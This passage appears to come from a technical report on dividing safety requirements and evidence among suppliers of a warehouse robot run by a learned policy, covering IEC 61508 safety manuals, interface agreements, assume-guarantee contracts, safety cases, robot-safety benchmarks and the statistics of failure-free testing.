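Ten workers an hour walk up to the example robot. If each visit stops it for 30 seconds, it loses five minutes an hour, or about 8% of its working time. That loss gives managers a reason to shorten the distance at which the scanner stops the robot, much as Uber delayed its test car's braking to avoid false alarms. Fraunhofer IKS found that its safety envelope sometimes intervened when the learned controller would have finished safely on its own, but judged the lost productivity acceptable.

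A robot that slows down before stopping can recover some of the lost time. By the same formula, with the original gripper and steady braking, it needs only 1.31 m of separation at 0.25 m/s. It could keep working slowly while someone stands 1.5 m away, provided the scanner can monitor two zones and the safety controller enforces the lower speed.

Several safeguards together can also make the robot more cautious than any of their makers intended. If the policy keeps a wide margin, the filter adds its own and the scanner adds a third, the robot may be unable to reach the shelf. Kim and colleagues recommend coordinating the margins, giving the strictest limit to the module that can enforce it most precisely. The integrator is best placed to do this, but it needs each supplier to disclose the margin it has built in.

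### Training safety into the model instead

Some companies argue that learned safety should replace many of these safeguards. NVIDIA states that traditional safety no longer works as robots leave their cages for less structured spaces, and that AI-driven safety is the key. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells computing platforms for robots, but the limits of geometric filters support part of it. A rule based only on distance treats a knife and a spoon the same way, and a policy trained to behave safely is less likely to need correcting.

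Michael Bearman takes the opposite position in EHS Today, arguing that the system protecting workers must follow defined, verifiable logic and keep working when the AI is wrong. SupplyChainBrain identifies him as an executive of Vecna Robotics, so there is a commercial interest on this side too.

Kim and colleagues argue in more detail for modular guardrails. If safety is built only into the model, nothing stops a wrong output from reaching the motors. Separate modules can each be tested and replaced without retraining the policy, which helps when rules or workplaces change. Kim and colleagues accept that training improves typical behaviour, and they don't claim that guardrails make the model itself safe.

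The disagreement depends largely on whether a danger can be described in terms a sensor can measure. The case for a separate layer is strong when it can, as with a box moving toward a worker. But many of the dangers involved when a robot helps in a home depend on context, and a learned judgement may be the only protection available.

Relying on that judgement would also shift responsibility for the safety claim from the integrator to the model vendor. The vendor would have to support the claim for a VLA, a class of software for which ISO/IEC TR 5469 offers no method, and do so again with every monthly update.

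## Dividing requirements and evidence among the suppliers

A safety layer can protect workers whatever the policy does, but the integrator's claim for that layer still depends on other firms' figures. Calculating the scanner distance alone takes data from three hardware makers and the warehouse operator. The integrator can't check the inside of the scanner, and the scanner's maker has never seen the warehouse. Suppliers to process plants and car makers have the same problem, so they use standard documents to pass safety claims to their customers.

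### Compliant items and safety manuals

Under IEC 61508, a compliant item is a part supplied with evidence that it meets stated clauses of the standard. Its maker must also supply a safety manual, but a certificate is optional. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) notes that the standard sets no requirements for certificates and that anyone can issue one. A part with a certificate but no manual does not comply. The figures on a certificate may also describe the best case, while some configurations of the same product achieve no SIL.

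The manual is necessary because the maker knows how the part fails, while the integrator knows the rest of the safety function, the application and the maintenance arrangements. Often the maker can't tell whether a failure is dangerous. If the scanner reports a person who isn't there, the robot stops, which is harmless at the shelf but not when a heavy box is hanging over a walkway.

Failure rates cover random faults. For design mistakes, the maker states a systematic capability (SC) from 1 to 4, matching the four SILs. Reeve (2014), in *Systematic Capability for Elements*, gives the example of a temperature sensor with SC 2. Its measuring function meets the SIL 2 requirements for systematic faults if the buyer installs, uses and maintains it as the manual instructs.

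A maker can support an SC with a documented development process or a record of use in the field, and there is a separate route for existing software. A model vendor with hundreds of robots at work might favour the field record, but the 61508 Association explains that this route requires a clearly restricted function and experience with one specific configuration. A policy that accepts open-ended instructions doesn't have a restricted function, and one that changes every month never gets much use in a single configuration.

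Omron's *Suppliers Are Quoting That Their Products Conform To IEC 61508* explains that the maker of a part can't claim a final SIL for it, because a SIL applies to a whole safety function. Buyers therefore can't rely on SIL-rated parts alone. For example, if a safety function depends on three parts that each have a PFH of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is within the SIL 2 range, their combined PFH is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is only SIL 1.

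The example robot's total of 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ is about a third of the SIL 2 limit. However, the 61508 Association warns that equipment failure rates can be predicted only to within an order of magnitude, so the true total could exceed the limit. The integrator should ask each supplier for the range as well as the estimate.

According to Reeve, combining independent parts can raise the claim for systematic faults to at most one SC level above that of the weakest part, however many parts there are. Five SC 1 cameras therefore support no higher claim than two do.

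### Parts designed for an unknown buyer

ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, lets a supplier develop a safety element out of context, a part designed for safety-related use before anyone knows which vehicle it will go into. The supplier has to assume what the vehicle will need, and ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline* describes two lists of these assumptions. One contains the safety requirements the supplier assumed and then met. The other contains assumptions of use, which are conditions the buyer must fulfil.

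The buyer derives safety requirements from its own system and checks that the supplier's assumed requirements match them. It then checks that every assumption of use holds. If either check fails, the buyer must add safety measures or choose another part. Microchip, for example, tells integrators of its automotive chips that they must fulfil every assumption of use in the safety manual. ZVEI warns that buyers can easily miss this work.

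Robot integrators are likely to encounter parts developed for cars. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) reports a shortage of IEC 61508-compliant 3D lidars and computing platforms for machinery, and the standard's third edition begins to address the use of parts developed under ISO 26262, the automotive safety standard. A lidar whose maker assumed it would be used on a car on the road would need a careful check before it was used on a warehouse robot.

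Generic parts often include functions the buyer doesn't need. ISO 26262 accepts this if the buyer can ensure those functions stay inactive. In conventional software, an engineer can identify the unused functions and block them. A VLA's unused abilities are in the same weights as the abilities the warehouse needs, so the integrator has to block them from outside the model, for instance with a fixed list of instructions and an enforced limit on where the arm can move.

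Suppliers use assumptions of use to tell the buyer what they need from it. In the opening case, the buyer depended on the supplier instead. The integrator's scanner setting relied on the model vendor keeping the old reach, but nobody had told the vendor.

### Agreements on who does what

Car makers handle two-way dependencies with a development interface agreement. Its purpose, under ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), is to describe the roles and responsibilities of customer and supplier. Each side names a safety manager, and the two sides agree on the activities each will carry out, the documents they will exchange and the safety targets, according to slides from Fraunhofer.

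*Integration of Development Interface Agreement, Supplier Safety Assessment and Safety Management* (Frese of Ford, Hatebur and colleagues, 2018) describes how a customer and supplier divide responsibility for documents when developing driver assistance systems. For each document, their development interface agreement states who is responsible for it, when the other side receives it, whether that side receives all of it, and whether it will approve the document, spot-check it or only read it. Some documents never leave the supplier, so the customer inspects them on site. A model vendor that regards its training data as a trade secret could likewise let the integrator inspect the data on site to check whether they include crouching workers.

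The standard doesn't specify how the parties should split the technical responsibilities, because it has to suit many kinds of project. A complete agreement can therefore still leave a hazard that nobody is responsible for. Timing is another difficulty. Frese and colleagues found that one firm's documents often depend on another firm's milestones, so they recommend writing these dependencies down. When a new policy arrives every month, the integrator has only a few weeks to review each one.

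ISO exempts some off-the-shelf parts from these requirements, including software developed as a safety element out of context. A policy doesn't qualify for the exemption just because it is sold unchanged to many customers. Its developer would need to have followed the standard and documented its assumptions, which the buyer would then validate.

### Contracts that engineers can calculate with

Engineers can also write these promises as mathematics. An assume-guarantee contract is a pair C = (A, G): if the inputs and surroundings satisfy the assumptions A, the part's outputs satisfy the guarantees G. Outside A, the part may do anything. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the rule for combining contracts. Once every guarantee has been widened to include the cases where its assumption fails, two contracts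 compose as

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The combined system keeps both guarantees. Its surroundings have to satisfy both assumptions, except in cases that the parts themselves rule out.

Suppose the brakes stop the robot within 0.4 s if its speed is at most 1.0 m/s and the arm's load is at most 15 kg. A speed limiter guarantees a speed of at most 1.0 m/s, with no conditions of its own. When the integrator combines the two, the limiter meets the speed condition, leaving the load condition, which only the warehouse operator can meet.

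The reverse operation is more useful to an integrator that has one part left to buy. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) defines the quotient of the system's contract C₁ and the contract C₂ of the parts already chosen:

C₁/C₂ = (A₁ ∩ G₂, (G₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(A₁ ∩ G₂))

This is the least demanding contract that the missing part can meet while the whole system still meets C₁. Suppose the integrator has fixed the scanner distance at 2.05 m and is choosing brakes. After the reaction time and margins, 0.84 m remains, so the stopping time Tₛ and distance Dₛ must satisfy

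1.6Tₛ + Dₛ ≤ 0.84 m

The original arm and base need 1.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.84 m, so they narrowly pass. With the heavier gripper they need 1.26 m, so the integrator can reject the combination before assembling it.

The formula also puts A₂ among the new part's guarantees, so the new part must not violate the assumptions of the parts already chosen. For example, the scanner assumes a clear view, so an arm that holds boxes in front of it fails the contract even if its brakes are excellent.

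Under a related rule, called refinement, a new version of a part can replace the old one if it assumes no more and guarantees at least as much. A policy that needs the cameras in a new position fails this test even if it unpacks pallets faster.

### Probabilities for learned parts

No one can guarantee that a learned detector will always find a person. *ScenicProver* (2025) gives the probability that a run satisfies the contract. A run also satisfies the contract when the assumption fails, so an integrator needs to read this figure carefully. Suppose a vendor does 1,000 runs, the assumption holds in 100 of them, and the detector misses the person in 10 of those 100. The contract is satisfied in 99% of all runs, but the detector missed the person in 10% of the runs where the assumption held. The integrator should ask for this second failure rate.

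Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, give a learned component a separate guarantee for each situation. The method has four steps.

1. Engineers divide the operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night.
2. For each situation they count successes r and failures s, from tests or from a detector that runs without controlling anything.
3. They calculate the belief in success, r/(r + s + 2), and the uncertainty, 2/(r + s + 2). The expected success rate is the belief plus half the uncertainty.
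4. They weight each situation by how often it occurs to get an overall figure.

If the system can't identify its situation with certainty, it divides each result among the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, with an 80% chance of rain and a 20% chance of dry weather, it counts a miss as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather.

The first evaluation simulated eight situations with known failure rates. After 5,000 cycles, the estimates were close to the true rates, with wider uncertainty for the rarer situations. The second evaluation used a detector trained on road images.

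| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The overall figure doesn't show that the detector did poorly in fog, or that the fog result is based on 22 people. These rates count every labelled person in an image, including distant and half-hidden ones, so they don't measure how often the detector would miss someone walking up to a machine.

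The method's most useful feature for the example robot is that it splits the work between the detector maker, who can supply the success rate for each situation, and the warehouse operator, who alone knows how often each situation occurs. A site with clear daylight half the time and fog at dawn the other half would have an expected success rate of 45%, not 65%.

Herd and colleagues list several limits. Ten yes-or-no conditions already produce 1,024 situations, most with little data. Situations that nobody listed have no effect on the figures. Old evidence never loses weight, so a detector could keep a good record after its performance declines.

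They also evaluated only single components and left combining several contracts to future work. An integrator can still put a conservative bound on the combined failure rate. If a detector fails in 1% of cases, and a planner fails in 2% of the cases where the detector was right, the pair fails in at most 3% of cases. This holds only if both figures come from the same mix of situations and the planner was tested on the detector's real outputs. Suppliers who test separately will rarely have met both conditions.

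### What a policy's safety manual would contain

Model vendors often describe safety in terms of training. Xu and colleagues report that Google trained Gemini Robotics further on safety data so that it would follow written principles. Such training may well make dangerous behaviour rarer. An integrator can learn from the vendor's description how it tried to make the model safe, but a guarantee would also have to include the remaining failure rate and the conditions under which that rate holds.

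An integrator may get even less evidence with open-source software. It is commonly licensed "as is", with no warranty that it suits any purpose, so an integrator that downloads a policy on those terms has to produce the missing evidence itself.

The customer may also need to write part of the manual. With Physical Intelligence's fine-tuning service, the vendor knows what data the original model was trained on and the customer knows what is in its own recordings, so neither can state the fine-tuned model's operating conditions alone.

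The 61508 Association publishes a 22-item checklist for safety manuals. Several items translate well to a policy that carries no safety function.

| Item for a conventional part | Equivalent for the example robot's policy |
|---|---|
| Identifier and revision | Versions of the weights and of the file that converts outputs into movements |
| Intended applications | Box types, pallet heights, lighting and the instructions the vendor tested |
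| Timing limits | Longest delay from image to command, and what happens when a chunk arrives late |
| Failure modes and rates | Separate rates for dropped boxes, pushing against an obstacle and freezing |
| Restrictions in use | Camera positions and lenses, controller gains, command rate, gripper |
| Functions not to use for safety | Any ability to notice and avoid people |
| How to report problems | A contact who can withdraw a version |

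Outside researchers have already measured the effects listed in some of these entries, such as the effect of a new gripper or a different controller gain. Those tests ran in simulation, so a vendor could publish similar figures for its own model at modest cost.

### Responsibility that stops at one's own part

Better documents won't help if each firm thinks safety is somebody else's job. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed for a 2023 study of AI supply chains took responsibility only for the parts they directly controlled and could overlook harm elsewhere. The interviews are a few years old and were not specifically about robots, but *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the same pattern. It calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records make failures hard to trace and each firm can plausibly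 blame another.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons, besides carelessness, why an organization using an AI system may not know about a risk. A supplier may keep the information confidential, or may not know that it has created a risk. The risk may also arise only from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies, as in the opening case. The paper proposes allocating responsibility by each firm's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, while keeping the organization using the system primarily responsible.

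Dividing requirements and evidence among the suppliers is close to asking who can know about, test and control each danger. For the example robot, the answer has to reach people who would otherwise consider only their own part, so it should be short enough for them to read.

### An interface agreement for the example robot

The figures below are hypothetical but consistent with the earlier calculations. The arm moves at up to 0.4 m/s and the base at up to 0.6 m/s. The agreement covers only safety information, and the commercial contract covers who pays after an accident.

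| Party | Assumes | Guarantees | Evidence | Notice of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | Cameras within 1 cm of the drawing; agreed gripper, gains, command rate and instructions | Empties 95 of 100 pallets with the safety layer running; discards remaining commands after a stop; claims no protection of people | Trials of this version; list of conditions varied in training | 14 days before each version, with its reach and delay; no update without the integrator's consent |
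| Arm maker | Gripper and box up to 15 kg together; speed limit set at 0.4 m/s | Stops in 0.4 s and 0.08 m; stays in the set space; PFH 1 × 10⁻⁷ | Safety manual; stopping tests at full load | 60 days before new firmware or brakes |
| Base maker | Dry, level floor; speed limit set at 0.6 m/s | Stops in 0.4 s and 0.12 m; PFH 1 × 10⁻⁷ | Safety manual; braking tests | 60 days before new firmware or brakes |
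| Scanner maker | Clean window, clear view, nobody hidden behind a pallet | Reports a person in 0.06 s; PFH 1 × 10⁻⁷ | Safety manual; tests under IEC 61496 | 60 days before new firmware; faults at once |
| Integrator | Every other row | Robot at rest before it reaches a person walking at up to 1.6 m/s; whole function's PFH 3.1 × 10⁻⁷; settings and mountings as suppliers specify | Safety case; tests of the assembled robot | Before changing any part or setting; near misses to all suppliers within a week |
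| Warehouse operator | Handbook is complete and current | Boxes within the weight limit; no scooters nearby; dry floor; window cleaned every shift; nobody crouches behind a pallet | Weights from stock records; cleaning log; site walks | Before new box types or layouts; new working habits at once |

The integrator can check the agreement by matching each assumption with a guarantee in another row. For example, the operator guarantees the dry floor that the base maker assumes, and the integrator sets the speed limit that the arm maker assumes. An assumption with no match is a hazard that nobody has accepted. The numbers also need to be consistent. Here, the two stopping distances add up to the 0.2 m in the scanner calculation, and the scanner uses 0.06 s of the reaction time, which leaves 0.04 s for the safety controller.

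Although the model vendor's row contains the least about protecting people, the vendor still has to report the reach of each version. If it forgot, the limit on the arm's space would protect workers, but the robot would keep stopping in front of the low boxes.

### Joining the rows in a safety case

A safety case explains why the robot is safe by linking claims to evidence, which a table of promises doesn't do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument as the bridge between claims and evidence. For the example robot, the top claim might be that a moving robot will not strike a worker in this warehouse. Five smaller claims support it.

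1. The integrator has identified the ways the robot could strike someone. The evidence is its hazard analysis, to which the shift leaders contributed.
2. The scanner's distance is long enough, with the arm at the edge of its permitted space.
3. The stop function reaches SIL 2. The evidence is the sum of the suppliers' PFH figures and the systematic capability of each part.
4. The policy can't disable or weaken the stop function, whatever it commands.
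5. The warehouse stays within the conditions that the first four claims assume.

The branch of the safety case about the policy can follow a published pattern. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) sets out a process for building the safety case of a learned component. Its deployment stage needs four inputs. For the example robot, the integrator supplies the system's safety requirements and a description of the system, the warehouse operator supplies a description of the environment, and the model vendor supplies the model. AMLAS requires the whole stage to be repeated for every update, so monthly updates would mean monthly work for all three firms.

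AMLAS was not written for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) adds two patterns for systems that do. One supports the claim that a vehicle rejects dangerous instructions, and the other supports the claim that it accepts safe ones. Each pattern divides its claim by situation, such as changing lanes or reversing, and then points to the system's documentation for evidence. The robot needs both patterns. It should refuse an instruction to put the empties by the door when the door is a fire exit, but obey the same instruction in the storeroom.

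The evidence for these patterns is still thin. Yu and colleagues applied them to one driving system, and their top claim is limited to a simulator. They show how to organize the argument but haven't yet measured whether a vehicle assured this way has fewer accidents.

### When nobody can check an assumption

The fifth claim is the weakest. The scanner maker assumes that nobody is hidden behind a pallet, and the warehouse operator guarantees it, so the two rows match. But no sensor on the robot can detect a worker crouching there to cut a strap, and a busy shift leader may not notice either.

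If a worker crouches in one of every thousand approaches, the assumption behind the scanner fails about 30,000 times as often as the stop function, so a better safety controller would barely reduce the risk to the worker behind the pallet.

The mathematics also shows that an injury could occur without any supplier breaching its contract, because a contract requires nothing when its assumptions don't hold. If the arm hit the crouching worker, the makers of the scanner, arm and base would all have kept their contracts, and the only rule broken would be one that the operator had no practical way to enforce.

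The integrator has better options than a stricter rule. It could give the operator a strap-cutting station away from the robot, or add a camera that can only trigger extra stops. It could also have the robot leave a pallet alone until a worker presses a button to confirm that the area behind it is clear. This still relies on people, but they only have to check one thing, just before the robot handles the pallet.

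The model vendor's assumptions can be even harder to check. An engineer can measure whether a camera is within 1 cm of its position in the drawing, but there is no such test for "scenes similar to the training data". That assumption shouldn't appear in the agreement unless the vendor turns it into a list of conditions or supplies a monitor for it.

Lee and colleagues note that a third party may update a model outside the system owner's control, so the owner can't freeze the configuration it assured. If the policy runs on the vendor's server, the integrator can't verify from the robot which version is running. It can require a version number with every chunk and have the robot reject any chunk with an unapproved number, but it still has to trust the vendor to label its versions honestly.

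## Testing the parts and the assembled robot

For each supplier's promise, the interface agreement lists evidence such as braking tests or trials of the current policy version. No single party can run all of these tests.

In the table, "standard" means that a published standard specifies the tests, and "law" means EU law. "Good practice" means that only a contract would oblige the party to run them.

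| Party | What it can test alone | What it cannot know | What it passes on | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | Task success and rule-breaking, in simulation and on its own robots | This robot's gripper, scanner and site | To the integrator: rates for each task, with the conditions tested | Good practice |
| Arm maker | Stopping time and distance at full load | How far the policy reaches | To the integrator: stopping figures and PFH | Standard (ISO 10218-1) |
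| Base maker | Braking on a dry, level floor | How heavy the boxes are and how far out the arm holds them | To the integrator: braking figures and PFH | Standard (ISO 3691-4), if the base counts as a driverless truck |
| Scanner maker | Detection of test objects, and response to faults | Where the integrator mounts the scanner | To the integrator: response time, PFH and the objects it misses | Standard (IEC 61496) |
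| Integrator | The whole robot, with real boxes and dummies | What workers will do once they are used to the robot | To the operator: settings, limits and handbook | Standard (ISO 10218-2) and law for the finished robot; good practice for staged exposure |
| Warehouse operator | The robot with its own boxes, floor and shifts | What changed inside a new policy version | To the integrator: near misses and new habits | Law for the inspection before first use; good practice for the supervised trial |

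The model vendor is the only supplier whose tests rest on good practice alone.

### What a model vendor's success rates leave out

Vendors mostly report how often a policy completes a task. Running one model on several robots also shows how much its skill depends on the hardware. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 drives both a humanoid and a two-armed robot with grippers. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), an article on an AI company's site, reproduces the eleven published success rates, which range from 32% to 92%. The humanoid picked things up from a shelf in 76.3% of attempts, from a table in 68.4% and from the floor in 45.7%. An integrator whose robot must clear the bottom layer of a pallet should look at the floor rate, which an average would hide.

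No vendor can try every combination of parts. Google DeepMind has not tested its models on every make or model of robot, according to *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*. Google DeepMind (2026) also lists poor generalization to unfamiliar tasks as a known limitation of the version that runs on the robot. In the model card for its planning model, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the company forbids safety-critical uses where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Lifting boxes beside workers seems to be such a use unless something else protects the workers.

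A success rate also leaves out any damage done during the task. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 200 simulated household tasks in which a policy can reach the goal and still break a safety rule. A program checks every step against written rules that something must never happen, or must not happen until something else has. For the example robot, such rules could be "never tip the box" and "do not lift until the worker has pressed the button". Among policies trained on the benchmark's own demonstrations, between 6% and 21% of successful runs broke a rule. Two of these policies had nearly equal success rates, 32.0% and 31.8%, but one broke rules six percentage points more often.

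A low rate of rule-breaking can mislead too. Off-the-shelf policies looked 78% to 83% safe, but they completed under 2% of the tasks, and in at least half of their safe runs they never touched an object. Peng and colleagues separate the two effects:

runs with a violation = runs in which the policy touches something × violation rate in those runs

For π₀.₅, training raised the first factor from 41% to 84% and cut the second from 54% to 21%, so violations fell from about 22% to 18% of runs. Training also lowered the second factor for SmolVLA, a smaller policy, but violations rose from 16.8% to 37.3% of runs because the policy attempted much more. An integrator should ask the vendor for both factors, since a policy that mostly stands still will pass a test that counts only violations.

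### Tests of judgement about dangerous requests

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether a model recognizes physical danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second, ASIMOV-2.0, and reports how models available in September 2025 scored on it.

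| Part | Material | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 319 written scenes based on US hospital injury reports | Which injury is most likely, and what would a given action do to the risk? | The three largest models averaged 92.3% on the injury; the best scored 74% on the action |
| Video | 287 generated clips of 5 to 10 seconds | When is the last moment at which a robot could prevent the injury? | Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human raters in 56% of clips |
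| Constraints | 164 images, each with a rule about the robot's body | Which objects may the robot handle? | Models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

In the constraints test, the rule might allow each arm to carry up to 10 kg, require both arms for heavier objects, and forbid anything over 20 kg. The model marks points on the image, and a single point on a forbidden object counts as a violation. An integrator could run the same test cheaply with photographs of the warehouse's own boxes. The video result is less reassuring than it looks, because a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m in half a second.

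Newer models score much higher on related tests. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports large gains in following safety instructions and in detecting people nearby, and Utomo gives the values from the company's chart.

| Model | Follows safety instructions | Detects people, 1 m test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 (April 2026) | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
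| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (July 2026) | 97.9% | 93.0% |

The latest addition, ASIMOV-Agentic, covers models that direct a robot by calling other software. According to Parada, it tests whether the model refuses unsafe calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. Utomo notes that the launch announcement gave no score for ASIMOV-Agentic.

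These benchmarks test models that plan or answer questions, but the example robot's policy outputs movements directly, so a high score would be useful to the integrator only if such a planner sat above the policy. Jindal and colleagues also discarded scenes on which their human raters disagreed, so the hardest judgements are missing. *ARC* (2026) states that ASIMOV-Agentic doesn't certify any system or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site. An error rate of 7% in detecting people is far above the miss rate that PL d allows, and Google DeepMind describes its models' ability to stop for nearby people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

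Some vendors also search for failures automatically. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes software that keeps generating adversarial situations to find weaknesses. This can uncover dangerous requests that testers would not have thought of. Because the search deliberately picks hard cases, the share that end in failure does not estimate the failure rate in ordinary use.

### Fault injection and life tests

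The makers of scanners, brakes and relays have an easier job, because one unit behaves much like the next and the design stays the same for years. In fault injection, an engineer deliberately breaks something, for example by cutting a wire, shorting an output or corrupting a message, and checks that the device notices and signals a stop in time. The result is the diagnostic coverage, DC, the share of dangerous faults that the device catches by itself. For a simple device, the remaining rate is roughly

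PFH ≈ λ_D × (1 − DC)

where λ_D is the rate of all dangerous faults. If the scanner suffers two dangerous faults per million hours and catches 95% of them, its PFH is 1 × 10⁻⁷, the figure its maker promises in the agreement. The estimate is only as good as the list of faults the engineer tried.

Life tests measure wear. The maker switches relays on and off until they fail and finds B10_D, the number of operations by which 10% of units have failed dangerously. ISO 13849-1, the standard that defines performance levels, converts this into an average time to a dangerous failure:

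MTTF_D = B10_D / (0.1 × operations per year)

Suppose a brake relay has a B10_D of two million. The maker can support that figure with 95% confidence if 29 relays each complete two million operations with no dangerous failure, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. At one operation a second, this takes 23 days. Testing this fast assumes that relays wear out through use and not through age, so dust and corrosion need separate tests.

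The relay maker can't calculate the relay's MTTF_D, because it doesn't know how often the robot stops. Ten stops an hour for 4,000 hours a year give 40,000 operations a year and an MTTF_D of 500 years. If a new policy makes the robot stop three times as often, the MTTF_D drops to 167 years, even though the relay hasn't changed.

### Bringing the whole robot closer to people

The integrator is the first party that can test the robot with its real gripper, loads and safety layer. It can't put workers near an untested machine, so it exposes people to the robot in stages.

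1. The policy receives live camera images with the arm's motors switched off, and the integrator checks whether the movements it commands would stay inside the permitted space.
2. The robot handles empty boxes at low speed inside a fence.
3. Still inside the fence, it lifts the heaviest boxes at full speed while dummies cross the scanner's field. The integrator unplugs the scanner, delays some chunks of actions and cuts the network connection to see what the robot does.
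4. Trained staff work beside the robot, each carrying an emergency stop.
5. Ordinary workers share one aisle with it.

Before each stage, the integrator writes down the results that would allow the robot to move on. Otherwise the integrator will tend to advance the robot to meet a delivery date. The integrator should also combine difficulties in stage 3, such as a heavy box in poor light, because in perturbation experiments combined changes reduced policies' performance more than the effects of the single changes would predict.

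*LEASH* (2026) shows the value of cautious preliminary trials on the real machine after simulation. It tested AI planners that command a robot arm on 92 risky tasks, in 3,312 simulated runs, before moving to a real arm. One planner, GPT-6 Luna, completed the simulated tests but moved the real arm unpredictably in preliminary trials, so the researchers kept it out of the physical evaluation to protect the operators and the robot. That evaluation had only 13 runs per configuration, and even a perfect score in 13 runs would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 21%.

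Where possible, the integrator should measure a quantity rather than just record a pass. Suppose 30 stops at full load average 0.17 m with a standard deviation of 5 mm. If stopping distances follow a normal distribution, the integrator can say with 95% confidence that 99.9% of stops are shorter than about 0.19 m (the average plus four standard deviations). If it recorded only whether each stop was under 0.20 m, it would need 2,995 passes in a row to say with the same confidence that 99.9% of stops meet that limit.

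### Acceptance test and supervised trial

In the acceptance test, the warehouse operator checks that the robot delivered is the one the integrator tested. The operator compares the version numbers of the policy and the conversion file with those in the agreement, measures the scanner distance with a dummy and a tape measure, and tests the robot with the warehouse's heaviest box on its worst stretch of floor. A vendor's demonstration can't replace these checks because, as Koetsier (2026) notes in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, a polished demo shows only what a robot can do under ideal conditions.

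A supervised trial then runs for some weeks, with someone from the integrator on site, mainly to find habits and situations that nobody listed. In a trial of 160 working hours, workers walk up to the example robot about 1,600 times. If they crouch behind a pallet in one approach out of a thousand, the observer has an 80% chance of seeing it. The trial is much weaker as evidence that accidents are rare. After 160 hours without a dangerous event, such events could still occur as often as once in 53 hours.

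### How little a clean record proves

That last figure comes from the same reasoning as the 3/n limit on the learned detector's miss rate. Suppose a robot fails with probability p in each trial. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the results leave open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
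|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A robot that fails on average once in 17 trials has about one chance in twenty of completing 50 trials without a failure. Fifty clean trials therefore put the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate at about 5.8%, and a single failure among the 50 raises it to 9.1%.

For failures per hour, the corresponding condition is e^(−λT) = 0.05, where λ is the failure rate and T is the number of hours without a failure, so T ≈ 3/λ. To show fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, the top of the range for SIL 2 and PL d, a fleet needs about three million failure-free hours. A hundred robots running day and night would take 41 months. At a more realistic 4,000 hours a year each, they would take seven and a half years. One failure during the test raises the requirement to 4.7 million hours, or 65 months with all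 hundred robots running continuously.

A robot that barely meets the target has a 5% chance of passing this test, which requires three million hours without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, its true failure rate must be about 28 times lower than the target.

The example robot's policy changes every month, long before the test could end. In one month, the hundred robots collect about 73,000 hours. If none of them fails, the integrator can claim a failure rate below about 4 in 100,000 hours. That limit is 41 times the target and too high for any SIL.

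### Ways to need fewer hours

Evidence from earlier versions can count toward the total. If T is the number of clean hours on the current version, T₀ the number on earlier versions and w the weight given to the old hours, the limit becomes

λ < 3 / (T + wT₀)

If two million clean hours on earlier versions get full weight, the new version needs only one million more. Full weight assumes that the new version is no more dangerous than the old ones. With monthly updates, the choice of weight determines whether the robots can ever reach the required three million hours. If each update halves the value of all earlier evidence, the hundred robots never have credit for more than about 146,000 hours, a twentieth of the total. To reach three million, each version would have to inherit at least 97.6% of its predecessor's evidence. An integrator could defend that for an unchanged brake, but hardly for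 a policy that may have a longer reach.

Testers can also concentrate on the worst conditions. Suppose the integrator adds a camera to catch workers crouching behind pallets, who account for one in a thousand approaches. With ten approaches an hour, a million hours contain 10,000 crouching workers. To keep misses of crouching workers below one per million hours, the camera must miss fewer than one in 10,000. Supporting that claim takes about 30,000 crouching trials without a miss. Ordinary operation would need 30 million approaches to produce that many trials, but a dummy on a rail that crosses the camera's view once a minute would finish in 500 hours.

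The reduction in testing depends on the dummies looking like workers and on varying posture, clothing and light enough that the 30,000 trials don't largely repeat one another. It also depends on the warehouse operator's estimate of how often people crouch. If the true figure is one approach in a hundred, the same trials support a limit ten times worse. The result covers only crouching, so every other condition that matters needs its own evidence.

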